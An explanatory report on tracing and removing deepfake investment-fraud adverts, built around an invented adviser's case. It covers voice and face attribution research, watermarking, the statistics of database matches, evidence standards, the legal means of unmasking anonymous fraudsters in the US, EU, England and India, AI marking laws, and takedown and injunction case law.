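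Two related systems, *IDRetracor* (2024) and *DFREC* (2024), try to reconstruct a picture of the performer's face from the swap. *DFREC* also tries to recover the face of the person shown. Such a picture could help an investigator, but it needs careful handling because a model can generate a sharp, convincing face from very weak information. Witnesses who see it may then "recognise" somebody whom it happens to resemble. The labels "source" and "target" conflict here too, since FaceTracer calls the performer the "source", while the other two call the performer's face the "target".

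### The performer's voice

Voice conversion can also leave traces of the original speaker in the converted audio. *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion* (2025) found such traces even in a simple system that maps one fixed speaker to one fixed voice. This also worries people who lend their voices to commercial products, because the same analysis could identify an actor whom the provider had promised to keep anonymous.

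The Source Speaker Tracing Challenge of 2024 gave researchers a common test. A system compares two recordings in which software has replaced the speaker's voice, and decides whether the same person spoke both. That would help police link frauds before they have a suspect. Li and colleagues generated the test recordings with 16 conversion programs and trained a baseline system on eight. They measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts different speakers as often as it wrongly rejects the same one. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

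The baseline's error averaged about 14% on the eight programs in its training data (ranging from 6.7% to 32.9%) and about 27% on the eight others (9.5% to 45.4%). A version trained on just one program had an error of 9% on that program and between 36% and 51% on the other 15, so on some of them it was no better than guessing.

Later work has focused on this gap. TRIDENT, the system in *Expose Your Disguise*, has one branch that recognises the family of conversion software and another that isolates the voice of the person imitated. The main part uses both to find what remains of the performer's own voice. In tests on seven conversion methods, TRIDENT identified the performer with up to 90.99% accuracy, while an earlier system's accuracy had fallen below 10% on methods it had not been trained on. TRIDENT also worked over telephone and internet-call connections, and a version trained only on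 English worked on Spanish, French, German and Amharic.

That is a large improvement in two years, but the figure is a maximum, and the system can identify only people whose voices are already in its database. If the performer is missing, the correct output is no match. Zhang and colleagues also exclude text-to-speech, because it leaves no performer's voice to recover. Forcing a performer search on the adviser's advert to return the closest voice would produce the name of an innocent person.

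Ordinary speaker recognition is also risky because it can identify the wrong person. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (Gerstner, 2026) tested a standard program called TitaNet on converted speech from 46 people. When one person's speech drove a copy of another person's voice, TitaNet, without special training, accepted the copy as the second person. An investigator who made the same comparison on a fraudulent call could wrongly identify the person whose voice was copied as the speaker. Gerstner then retrained the program on 40 of the people to recognise the performer's manner of speaking. The results on the other six were promising, but six people are far too few to justify using the method as evidence about a stranger.

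### Movement as a signature

In face reenactment, the video shows only the copied face, so the performer's features may not appear at all, but the performer's way of moving remains. In *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing*, Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues (2026) try to recognise that way of moving from raw video.

Their method treats what the software sees in frame t as fₜ = a + μₜ. Here a is the appearance of the person shown, which hardly changes during a short clip, and μₜ is the performer's movement at that moment. Subtracting one frame from the next gives

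fₜ₊₁ − fₜ = μₜ₊₁ − μₜ,

so the appearance cancels and only the change in movement is left. The software does the subtraction on features it has learned, which worked better than subtracting the pixels directly.

The test measures how well the system can tell whether the person shown in a video also drove it. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the system ranks a random genuine pair of clips above a random impostor pair. A perfect system scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. This one scored 0.877, so it ranked the impostor pair higher about one time in eight. With only a still frame, it scored 0.610. The score rose from 0.813 with 16 frames to 0.891 with 128, about five seconds of video. On reenactment programs outside its training data, it scored between 0.833 and 0.872.

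The drop for unseen programs is smaller than in the voice challenge, which is encouraging, but the test covered only 35 people and three programs that predate diffusion models. Chapariniya and colleagues did not test attackers who disguise their movements. They also cite a rival team's finding that some systems of this kind learn to recognise the data set a clip came from instead of the person driving it. A system with that flaw can do well in laboratory tests and still fail on real cases.

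For now, the method is better suited to checking whether a named person drove an avatar than to finding the driver among strangers. For instance, it might support someone who denies having driven their own avatar. It would not help the adviser, because the gestures in the advert are her own.

### The recording that the fraudster copied

Cloned speech, unlike lip-synced footage, gives an investigator no visible clue to which of the adviser's recordings the fraudster copied.

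One way to trace a cloned voice is to mark recordings before publishing them, using a signal that cloning software will copy along with the voice. Timbre watermarking, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, hides the signal in the frequencies of the speech and repeats it throughout. The signal does not depend on the order or timing of the words, so it may reappear in speech from a new script. The team trained the system against a simulation of the steps that cloning programs share. In their tests, the mark survived several cloning programs and attempts to remove or overwrite it.

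That design assumes the fraudster trains a model on the marked recordings. Zero-shot tools, which the fraudster in the invented case may have used, skip that training. VoiceMark, a successor from 2025, puts the mark into the features that such tools use to represent a speaker. Its developers reported more than 95% accuracy in reading the mark after zero-shot cloning. Earlier methods reached around 50%, which is what guessing would produce for a string of ones and zeros.

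To identify one webinar among dozens, the adviser would have to put a different payload in each. Ten bits would distinguish 1,024 recordings, but reading all ten correctly is harder than reading any one of them. Gowal and colleagues distinguish bit accuracy (how often single bits are read correctly) from code accuracy (how often the whole payload is). If the detector reads each bit correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Designers can add spare bits to correct errors, but these take up room in a mark that has to stay inaudible.

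Even a good mark needs a detector that someone still maintains years later, and a record of which number went into which file. The mark would also have to survive compression by the web host before the fraudster downloaded the webinar, and by the social network afterwards. Marking can't help with the present advert because the adviser's webinar carried no mark. Her older recordings will also stay online unmarked, and a fraudster needs only one of them. Marking is worth considering for a broadcaster or an actor who publishes new material every week, but it comes too late for most people.

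### One match among 100,000 people

Suppose the police have converted speech from a fraudulent call and a database of 100,000 voices. If their matcher wrongly accepts 1% of innocent people, searching the whole database will return about 1,000 false matches. If the performer is in the database, the list probably also includes the right name, but nothing in the list shows which name that is.

The number of false matches to expect is the false-positive rate multiplied by the number of innocent people compared:

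| False-positive rate | 4 innocent people | 2,000 innocent people | 100,000 innocent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 0.00004 | 0.02 | 1 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular match is right. The odds after the test equal the odds before it, multiplied by the true-positive rate and divided by the false-positive rate. If the matcher accepts the real performer 99% of the time and a wrong person 1% of the time, the multiplier is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. For somebody picked out of the database with no other evidence against them, the odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and rise to 99 to 100,000, which is still only about a 0.1% chance that this person is the performer.

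If payment records and travel data had already reduced the case to five people, one of whom must be the performer, the odds for each would start at 1 to 4. A match would raise that person's odds to 99 to 4, or a probability of about 96%. The software and recording are the same as before, but the starting odds are different. An expert who reports only "a match, with 99% accuracy" leaves out those odds, which are needed to work out how likely it is that the matched person is the performer.

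The published tests mostly avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues tested FaceTracer on pools of 500 to 2,000 people that always included the right performer, and its accuracy held steady as the pool grew. They justify including the performer by assuming that the users will be police forces with large databases. They also suggest a threshold that would filter out faces with no match. The assumption may be fair for an ordinary domestic fraud, but it is much less so for a scam centre in Southeast Asia staffed by people trafficked from many countries. A German police database is unlikely to hold their faces, and if it doesn't, every match will be false.

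A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. At its equal-error setting, the 2024 challenge baseline would wrongly accept about 27,000 of 100,000 people if the fraudster used a typical unseen program. False matches tend to be people who resemble the performer, perhaps with the same accent or a similar face, so a second expert with similar software may well pick the same wrong person.

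### What a court would need

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party that calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and its acceptance among specialists. A German civil court usually appoints its own expert and weighs the evidence freely, so the judge is more likely to give a weak method little weight than to exclude it.

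Few of the methods above would do well under either system as the only proof of someone's identity. Before relying on one, a court should ask for:

- the file that the expert examined, where it came from, and every conversion it went through on the way;
- error rates for the same type of fake, at a similar level of compression, and preferably for the same program and language;
- the threshold, and proof that the expert fixed it before seeing the result;
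- the number of people compared, how the police chose them, and whether the method could have answered "none of these";
- a likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable the result is if the suspect was the performer than if someone else was;
- enough access for the other side's expert to repeat the analysis.

The last item is a problem for commercial watermark detectors. Rijo reports that Google bans bulk checking by software on its portal and keeps only a signature of each upload, for 24 hours. The adviser can save her result, but an opposing expert could not easily run thousands of files to measure how often the portal is wrong. A signed statement from the company, with the decoded payload and the error rate for that type of file, would be much better evidence than a screenshot reading "Watermark detected".

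Courts can accept weaker evidence at an earlier stage of a case. A watermark result or a plausible attribution may be enough for the adviser to ask a company to preserve its records, even without proof that the company's tool made the voice. Accusing a named performer requires much stronger evidence. If a match leads the police to a suspect and they find the unaltered footage on that person's phone, the case no longer depends on the match.

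## Finding the person behind the account

The adviser can tell from the advert which social network carried it, and a watermark or a forensic test may identify the voice-cloning company. To find the person behind the account, she needs the records that each company keeps about its customer, and usually a court order to obtain them. Companies delete many of these records after a set period, so she should start at once.

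### Save the advert before reporting it

The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, makes the largest platforms publish a searchable archive of adverts. Under Article 39, each entry must show the advert, the person on whose behalf it ran, the person who paid (if different), the dates, the main targeting criteria and the number of people it reached in each member state. The entry must stay online for a year after the advert last ran. But when a platform removes an advert as illegal or against its terms, the same article makes it take the content and both names out of the archive. The adviser should therefore save the entry before she asks for removal. She should also save:

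- the numerical ID of the account, because its owner can change the display name;
- the full link behind the advert's button, including any referral or campaign codes;
- the chat group's invitation link and the phone numbers of the "assistants";
- the bank account numbers or cryptocurrency addresses that viewers received;
- the date, time and time zone of every capture.

An expert can compute a hash of each saved file to show later that nobody has altered it since. A notary or forensic firm can also make a second capture, in case an opponent accuses the victim of editing her own screenshots.

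She can then ask the social network, the chat service and each likely tool provider in writing to preserve their records. In the United States, a company that is not a party to the dispute may have no duty to do so until it receives a subpoena or court order. Police have more power, because under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f) a US agency can require a service to keep existing records for 90 days and can renew the request once.

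In the letters, the adviser should ask for account, payment and generation logs. Account logs hold the sign-up details, the devices used and the IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Only an internet provider can match an IP address to a customer, so she may need a second order, and some providers delete the records needed for that match within days. Mobile networks often give many customers the same address, in which case she also needs the port number and the time of the connection to the exact second. Payment logs can lead to a cardholder. The voice-cloning company's generation logs, if it keeps any, may hold the uploaded sample and the script, and show which customer made the audio.

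### Court orders against someone with no name

In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to send subpoenas before the defendant appears. The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so many courts first want evidence that the claim is sound. New Jersey's 2001 *Dendrite* decision, which many courts elsewhere follow in some form, requires the claimant to try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements and support each element of the claim with evidence. A claim over a fraudulent advert should pass this test more easily than one over a political post, because commercial speech has weaker protection.

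The Stored Communications Act lets an online service give a private claimant a customer's name, payment details and login records, but generally not the contents of messages, even under a subpoena. So the adviser would have to get the chats from viewers who joined the group. A voice-cloning company might also argue that the fraudster's script counts as message content.

If she plans to sue in Germany, she can instead use 28 U.S.C. 1782, which lets a US federal court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign case. She must have an interest in that case, but the Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the case need only be within reasonable contemplation. The judge considers whether the foreign court would accept the evidence, whether the request evades foreign limits on gathering proof, and how great a burden it imposes. People in Japan have repeatedly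 used the statute in California to identify anonymous posters. A platform may reply that its Irish subsidiary holds European users' data, so the request should explain why the US company can obtain it.

English courts can order a third party to disclose information through a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 patent case. The applicant must show that someone arguably committed a wrong, that the information is needed to take action over that wrong, and that the respondent was mixed up in it, even innocently, and can probably supply the information. A platform that carried the advert should qualify as a respondent. The applicant normally pays the respondent's costs and can try to recover them from the wrongdoer later. Since October 2022, English court rules have allowed such applications against companies abroad if the aim is to identify a defendant for proceedings in England and Wales.

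The EU has no equivalent that covers every type of claim. Article 10 of the Digital Services Act sets out what an information order must contain, but the power to make one comes from other laws. An EU directive on intellectual property gives copyright owners a right to information about infringers, which the adviser could use if she owns the copyright in her webinar. But in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case against YouTube, that "addresses" in that directive means postal addresses, not email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses. Member states may give owners a right to more information. Germany's data protection act for digital services, the TDDDG, lets a court order the release of stored customer details when content violates a protected right and also amounts to a listed crime, such as defamation.

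Without going to a judge, the adviser can also ask the voice-cloning company whether it holds a recording of her and where it came from. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives her this right because her voice is her personal data. The company may withhold its customer's name to protect that person's rights, but confirming that it holds a recording would still show that she has the right company.

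A criminal complaint may be cheaper and quicker. Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let prosecutors in nearly all member states order a provider in another member state to hand over data directly, normally within ten days. In Germany, the victim's lawyer can then ask to inspect the investigation file.

Indian courts often order both removal and disclosure in a single order against unknown defendants, known as a John Doe or "Ashok Kumar" order. The finance educator Ankur Warikoo obtained one from the Delhi High Court in 2025 over deepfake videos that promoted investment groups. Such orders commonly direct platforms to hand over "basic subscriber information", which may be false because the fraudster entered it.

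### What the marking laws put in the file

A court order must be addressed to someone. Laws in the EU, California, China and India now require AI tools to mark their output, and those marks could identify the tool's provider.

| Law | Start date | What the file must carry | Who can read it | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 50(2) of the AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | A mark that AI made or manipulated the content; under the code, the provider's name is optional | Normally anyone, with the provider's free detector | No duty; the code allows logs of output |
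| California: SB 942, amended by AB 853 and SB 1000 | 2 August 2026; SB 1000's changes from 30 September 2026 | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content | Anyone, with a free verification tool | No duty in the marking rules |
| China: labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI status, provider's name or code, content number | Anyone who can open the file's metadata; platforms must check it | At least six months if the provider leaves off the visible label at the user's request |
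| India: amended IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | Where feasible, permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the tool | The rules require no public detector | No generation log; registration details for 180 days after an account closes |

The EU's later date comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the change. The fraudster generated the adviser's voice on 3 November, so if the tool was on the market before August, Article 50(2) did not yet require the company to mark that audio.

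Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which normally requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark for sound, pictures and video. The metadata must record whether AI made or manipulated the file, but including the names of the company and system and the time of generation is only "encouraged". The certificate behind the signature may name the company anyway, but social networks often strip metadata. The watermark that survives may not identify anyone until someone finds the right detector.

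IPTC (2026) notes that people now have to try each provider's detector in turn. Signatories to the code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a shared service or a readable signpost in the file. They must also offer each detection result as a signed download containing a hash of the file, the detector's identity and the time. The adviser could give a court this download instead of a screenshot.

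The code is much less helpful for the next step, identifying the company's customer. The first draft required fingerprinting and internal logging "where necessary", but the final version made both optional, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A company that does keep logs must limit them to output, give users control over how long it stores them, and delete them once they have served their purpose. The code also expressly creates no general commitment to retain prompts. A company could therefore comply fully and still be able to tell the adviser only that its model made the voice.

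Privacy is a reason for this restraint. In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026) objected that the rules on signed metadata lacked explicit privacy safeguards, and said that people disagree about which metadata counts as personal data. A log that identifies a fraudster would also identify a dissident who used the same tool. Courts could manage that conflict if companies kept the logs for a short, fixed time and released them only under a court order. That seems a better compromise than letting each company decide.

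Signing is voluntary, but Article 50 also binds providers that have not signed. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the part on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, the avatar company Synthesia and the voice company Resemble.ai. ElevenLabs and HeyGen, two well-known makers of cloned voices and avatars, were not on the list in September.

California's SB 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) requires a more useful mark, a unique identifier in each file. A company could use that identifier to look up the customer, but the marking rules do not make it keep the list that connects the two. The original law, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold with immediate effect, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains,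 so smaller voice-cloning services now have to comply if people in the state can use them.

Two other provisions of SB 1000 make identification harder. The free verification tool must not show a person's information found in a file unless that person has agreed. A provider also must not require personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter" as a condition of using its generator. Read literally, this could stop a voice-cloning company from demanding an identity document, because the chapter does not require one. A court might read it more narrowly, but a company that wants to check its customers has reason to ask for clarification.

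AB 853 extends the law to large platforms from 1 January 2027. They must detect standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. AB 2713, a 2026 bill, proposed changes to these duties, so a lawyer should check the current text. The Act set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, but the adviser could not collect it herself because it is payable in actions by the Attorney General or local government lawyers.

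China comes closest to requiring a full trail from a file to the user who generated it. Providers must put their name or code and a content number in the metadata, and platforms that detect this mark add their own details. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep that log for at least six months. Separate rules on "deep synthesis" have required providers to verify users' real identities since January 2023. A foreign victim would still need the Chinese authorities or courts to obtain the information. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so an overseas version of the same tool may work differently.

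India's identifier shows which tool was used but not who used it. However, the 2026 amendments require tool providers to warn users that the company may disclose an offender's identity to the victim where the law permits. This gives a recorded person a basis for asking the company directly, though a cautious company will probably wait for a court order.

### Where the trail ends

A fraudster who runs a model on their own computer needs no customer account, but marking laws place some duties on the model's developer and on sites that host it. From 2027, AB 853 forbids hosting sites from knowingly offering systems that do not place the required marks. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has switched off the marking, SB 1000 requires it to end the licence or send a notice within 72 hours, but expressly does not require it to look for such cases. The EU code accepts that a program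 running locally may be unable to keep its signing key secret. Someone could extract the key and sign other files with it, so a signature from such a program is weak evidence of where a file came from.

Tracing a stolen account leads first to its owner, who is another victim. The owner of a hacked advertising account may receive the adviser's letter, and even a lawsuit, without having seen the advert. The owner's records can still help, since the login history may show when someone took over the account from a new device, and the payment history may show a new card.

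Some fraudsters pay another person to open the account or make the recording. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in a cloned voice of President Biden. The security company Pindrop attributed the audio to ElevenLabs' software, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, then told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him to make the recording. Kramer admitted commissioning the calls, and the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Carpenter could name his client, but someone who rented out an advertising account to a stranger on a messaging app may know only a username.

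Foreign operators are even harder to identify. An order under section 1782 can produce login records from California, but if the connection belongs to a scam compound in Myanmar, the adviser has located only a building, and some of the people working there may be prisoners. She may do better to work with the defrauded viewers to trace their money. Their banks can identify the accounts that received the deposits, and a cryptocurrency exchange that cashed them out may have checked its customer's identity.

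### How many fakes could a mark trace?

The percentages in this calculation are illustrative assumptions. Suppose that 60% of fakes come from tools that sign or mark their output, fraudsters leave 30% of those marks in place, 30% of the remaining marks survive the platform, and 50% of those lead to a real user. The share traced is

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Out of 1,000 fakes, 600 start with a mark, 180 still have it when the fraudster uploads them, 54 have it after the platform processes them, and 27 lead to a user.

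| Link | Assumed rate | Total traced if this link alone reached 100% | Measured figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks its output | 60% | 4.5% | 38% of 50 image generators |
| Fraudster leaves the mark | 30% | 9% | None found |
| Mark survives the platform | 30% | 9% | Credentials: 0 of 8 platforms; SynthID watermark in pictures: 99.72% in tests |
| Mark leads to a real user | 50% | 5.4% | None found |

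Doubling any one rate doubles the total, and the two links at 30% have the most room to improve. Fraudsters will not follow a rule against removing marks, so the platform is the better target for regulation. A watermark that is hard to remove would improve both links.

The first measured figure comes from a 2025 survey by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, which found that 38% of 50 widely used image generators had adequate machine-readable marking. Using 38% instead of 60% lowers the total to 1.7%. However, the survey was done before any of the four laws took effect, and it counted tools, while the calculation needs the share of fraudulent files.

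Whether a mark survives upload to a platform depends on its type. All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed the content credential, which would reduce the total to zero. But eight is such a small sample that, even if the newspaper had picked the platforms at random, a true survival rate of up to about 31% would be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. Using the SynthID figure for pictures instead raises the total to 9%. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes the bill's author as accepting that some marking methods cannot yet withstand file compression or spoofing.

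Indicator's first audit covers the tool and the platform together, because its staff posted AI files without trying to remove the marks. Platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts (33%), while the assumptions imply 18% for those two links. Replacing 18% with 33% gives a total of 4.9%. The true figure may be higher, because a platform can read a mark without showing a label.

Nobody seems to have published how often fraudsters remove watermarks, or how often a provider's log leads to a real person. Finding these two figures matters more than measuring the others more precisely. Providers could publish the second by counting the requests they receive and the accounts they identify. The rates also depend on one another. A fraudster careless enough to leave a watermark may also have paid with their own card, so the rate at which logs lead to a real person has to be measured in cases where the watermark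 survived.

A paid advert also has an advertiser's account and a payment, whether or not any tool marked the video. If those records led to a real person in 20% of cases (another invented figure), independently of any marks in the file, the share traced by at least one of the two routes would be 1 − (0.973 × 0.80), or about 22%. The adviser should therefore seek her first order against the social network, and pursue the voice-cloning company at the same time if she can afford both.

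## Getting the fake taken down

The adviser has saved the advert and asked the companies involved to keep their records, so she can now try to get the advert removed. Her first step is to report it to the social network, which is free. If that fails, she can send a formal legal notice, complain to a regulator or ask a court for an injunction. She should not wait weeks for each step to fail, because German courts grant urgent injunctions only to people who act promptly.

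### Reporting the advert

Most large platforms have a form for reporting impersonation. The adviser has to say that the advert shows her and that she did not approve it, and the platform may ask for an identity document. She should report the account as well as the video. She should also report the chat group to the chat service, because the "assistants" can keep collecting deposits after the advert is taken down.

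Her report should cite the network's own rules against scams as well as German law. A network that removes an advert for breaking its rules normally removes it everywhere. If it acts only on German law, it may hide the advert in Germany and leave it running in California.

Reporting a fake can get it taken down within hours, but often fails. Bhatia's *Poland Wants Brussels to Fine Meta €250m* describes a test, published in November 2024 by Poland's national cybersecurity response team, CERT Polska, in which 106 of 122 reported scam adverts stayed online. The rate may have changed since.

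Each report also deals with one advert or account, but a campaign can have hundreds. The Polish television presenter Omenaa Mensah counted 263 adverts that misused her identity, according to UODO, Poland's data-protection authority. The operator of the German finance channel Finanzfluss reported nearly 260 violations, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026).

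### A formal notice

In the EU, a formal notice can end the hosting exemption for the advert it names. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act makes every host accept electronic notices, which should contain:

- the reasons why the content is illegal;
- its exact web address;
- the sender's name and email address;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the notice is accurate.

The notice counts as giving the host knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. The host must then act "expeditiously" to keep its exemption, but the Act sets no specific deadline. The host must also tell the adviser what it decided. If a large platform refuses to remove the content, she can challenge the refusal free of charge through its complaint system, or go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

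German courts applied a similar test before the Act. heise online's *Easily recognizable violation of personal rights* reports a ruling by the Nuremberg appeal court that YouTube must delete a video only if the violation is easy to recognise. The adviser's letter should therefore be simple and say that the advert shows her face and a copy of her voice, that she never spoke these words, and that she never agreed to the advert. A link to the genuine webinar would help the reviewer check.

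She can also ask a trusted flagger to send the notice. This is an organisation that a national regulator has approved for its expertise, its independence from platforms and the accuracy of its notices. Under Article 22, platforms must give its notices priority and decide on them without undue delay. Germany's trusted flaggers include HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, and the national federation of consumer organisations. A trusted flagger cannot order removal, and it may decline a case outside its field.

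The adviser should send her notice through the platform's official form and also have a lawyer email it. In June 2024 the Frankfurt appeal court rejected a claim by Michael Blume, a state commissioner against antisemitism, over defamatory comments on X. According to HateAid's *Verleumdungen auf Social Media* (2024), the court held that a report through the form X then provided was not enough to make X liable.

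A later Munich case shows that removal can take weeks even when claimants use the platform's forms and have lawyers write to it. OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026), an appeal judgment, concerns fake profiles on Meta's services. The claimants reported the profiles through Meta's forms between 27 March and 2 April 2025, and their lawyers emailed Meta on 11 April. After the claimants had obtained an injunction, Meta removed the profiles between 30 April and 6 May, at least four weeks after the reports and 19 to 25 days after the lawyers' email.

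The court held that this was too slow. It also held that the claimants did not have to explain in their notice why the profiles were not satire or accounts of people with the same name, since Meta was better placed to check who ran them.

### Asking a regulator to act

A data-protection authority can sometimes order a platform to stop showing an advert before any court has heard the case. Rafał Brzoska, the founder of the Polish parcel-locker company InPost, complained to UODO, Poland's data-protection authority, about deepfake adverts in which he seemed to promote an investment platform. He had told Meta about them on 3 July 2024. On 5 August, UODO ordered Meta to stop showing adverts on Facebook and Instagram in Poland that used his real data, and it made a similar order for his wife, Omenaa Mensah.

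Meta's European company is based in Ireland, so the Irish authority would normally take the lead. UODO relied on Article 66(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets another national authority act alone for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. In *Meta is not allowed to publish advertisements in Poland* (2024), UODO cites the damage to Brzoska's reputation and the danger to viewers' savings, and finds a "clear probability" that Meta was breaking data-protection law.

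About a week after the order, Brzoska said new fakes were still appearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polish ‘Locker King’ Takes on Meta Over Fake Ads, Images* (2024). Meta challenged both orders and asked an administrative court in Warsaw to suspend them, arguing that it would have to spend heavily on proactive monitoring. The court refused on 10 December because Meta had offered only general assertions, as UODO's *WSA refused to suspend the enforcement of the decisions* explains. By then the three months had passed. Meta later withdrew its challenges, according to UODO's *Meta withdrew complaints against the President of the Personal Data Protection Office*, so the court never decided whether the orders were lawful.

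Meta has since introduced a tool that compares faces in adverts with a database of well-known people who have agreed to take part. A match starts a procedure that ends in the advert's removal, according to UODO's *PL SA cooperates with online platforms to increase the protection* (2025). Unlike a notice, the tool could catch a new fake that nobody has reported. But Brzoska's lawyer, Maciej Ślusarek, told the Polish news site XYZ.pl for *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta’s advertising model* that scam adverts showing Brzoska still appear. A fund owned by Brzoska and Mensah is an investor in XYZ.pl.

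The adviser could ask her own state's data-protection authority to use the same power. The authority would have to accept that her case is urgent, and its order would be temporary and national. She should also tell BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, which publishes warnings about investment offers that misuse a real firm's identity. A warning does not remove the advert, but it may reach people before they pay. A complaint to Germany's Federal Network Agency under the Digital Services Act is less useful for a single advert. That procedure deals with a platform's failure to meet its duties, and the agency would usually pass the case to Ireland.

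### Injunctions and the search for copies

An injunction is the strongest remedy against re-uploads because a court can order the platform to prevent them and fine it if it fails. The leading German decision on deepfakes concerns Eckart von Hirschhausen, a doctor and television presenter. A fake video showed him advertising a weight-loss product, and Meta removed it after he reported it. A nearly identical video then appeared, with a different headline and a slightly altered presentation, and Meta removed it only after a second notice.

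In November 2024 the Frankfurt Regional Court refused an injunction against Meta over two deepfake videos. The appeal court partly reversed this on 4 March 2025. According to MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*, Meta was not liable for the first video because it had not known about it and had no duty to check uploads in advance. It was liable for the second because, once it knew about the first, it had to look for equivalent content without another notice.

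SKW Schwarz, the law firm that represented Hirschhausen, sets out which copies the platform had to find. They include posts with the same text and pictures, and also posts in which someone has changed:

- the resolution, size or cropping;
- the colour filter or frame;
- typographical characters;
- a caption or similar element, if the overall meaning stays the same.

The court considered this search technically possible and reasonable, and Meta could not appeal. But a fraudster can easily make bigger changes than these. If they typed a new script and lip-synced it to another of the adviser's webinars, the result would probably count as a new fake, and she would need to send another notice.

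Platforms can find most simple copies with a perceptual hash, which changes only a little when someone crops or compresses a picture, unlike the hash in a content credential. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, turns each picture into 256 bits. Its developers suggest treating two pictures as a match if no more than 31 bits differ. Software can compare video frames in a similar way.

Most of the picture in a lip-synced fake is real, so a system that searches for copies of the fake advert could also remove the adviser's genuine webinar. Comparing the soundtracks would help to tell them apart.

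The Munich court applied the Frankfurt approach to fake profiles in January 2026. Meta argued that the injunction covered only the web addresses it listed. The court held that the injunction also covered new accounts that were identical or essentially the same. But the court doubted whether claimants could obtain a ban on every future fake profile using their name or picture.

Other claimants have lost part of their case because their request was too broad. In March 2026 the Warsaw Court of Appeal upheld an interim injunction for Mensah, whose claim described specific false stories about her death, assault or arrest. It set aside Brzoska's because the wording could have forced Meta to filter broad categories of content, including ordinary posts by businesses. Ślusarek plans to file a narrower request.

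The Frankfurt Regional Court also granted only part of a request in September 2026, when it ruled for Finanzfluss and its co-founder Thomas Kehl. It rejected the abstract parts but banned specific examples and variations with the same core, including misspelt names such as "finanzfluss499". *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, though the judgment is not final. The adviser's lawyer should therefore attach the advert to the application and describe which features make another video equivalent.

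EU law limits how far courts can extend the search. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed orders against equivalent content only if the host does not have to make an independent assessment. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 2020) turned this into a practical test that requires either that a layperson can see the match at first glance or that technical means such as filtering software can detect it.

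The German politician Renate Künast is suing Meta over copies of a picture that attributes an invented quotation to her. Her case is now before the Court of Justice (Nicolaus, 2026, *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*), which will soon have another chance to define the duty. Its ruling could widen or narrow what the Frankfurt appeal court required for Hirschhausen.

An injunction does not guarantee fast removal either. A Frankfurt court imposed a €100,000 penalty on Meta in 2026 for deleting posts more than two weeks after a court deadline, according to The Portugal Post (2026). The posts identified a person in connection with military service, but a claimant with a deepfake injunction would have the same remedy.

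### Fixed deadlines in India, the United States and Singapore

Some countries give platforms a number of hours instead of a general duty to act quickly.

| Route | Who starts it | Time limit | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 16 notice | Anyone | "Expeditiously" | No general duty to monitor; a court can order a search |
| India: complaint about impersonation | The person shown, or someone acting for them | 2 hours | New complaint, unless a court order covers them |
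| India: court order or government notice | A court or authorised official | 3 hours | Depends on the order |
| US: TAKE IT DOWN Act | A person shown in an intimate image | 48 hours | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| US: copyright notice | The copyright owner | "Expeditiously" | Normally a new notice |
| Singapore: disabling direction | The authorities | Set in the direction | Can include identical copies |

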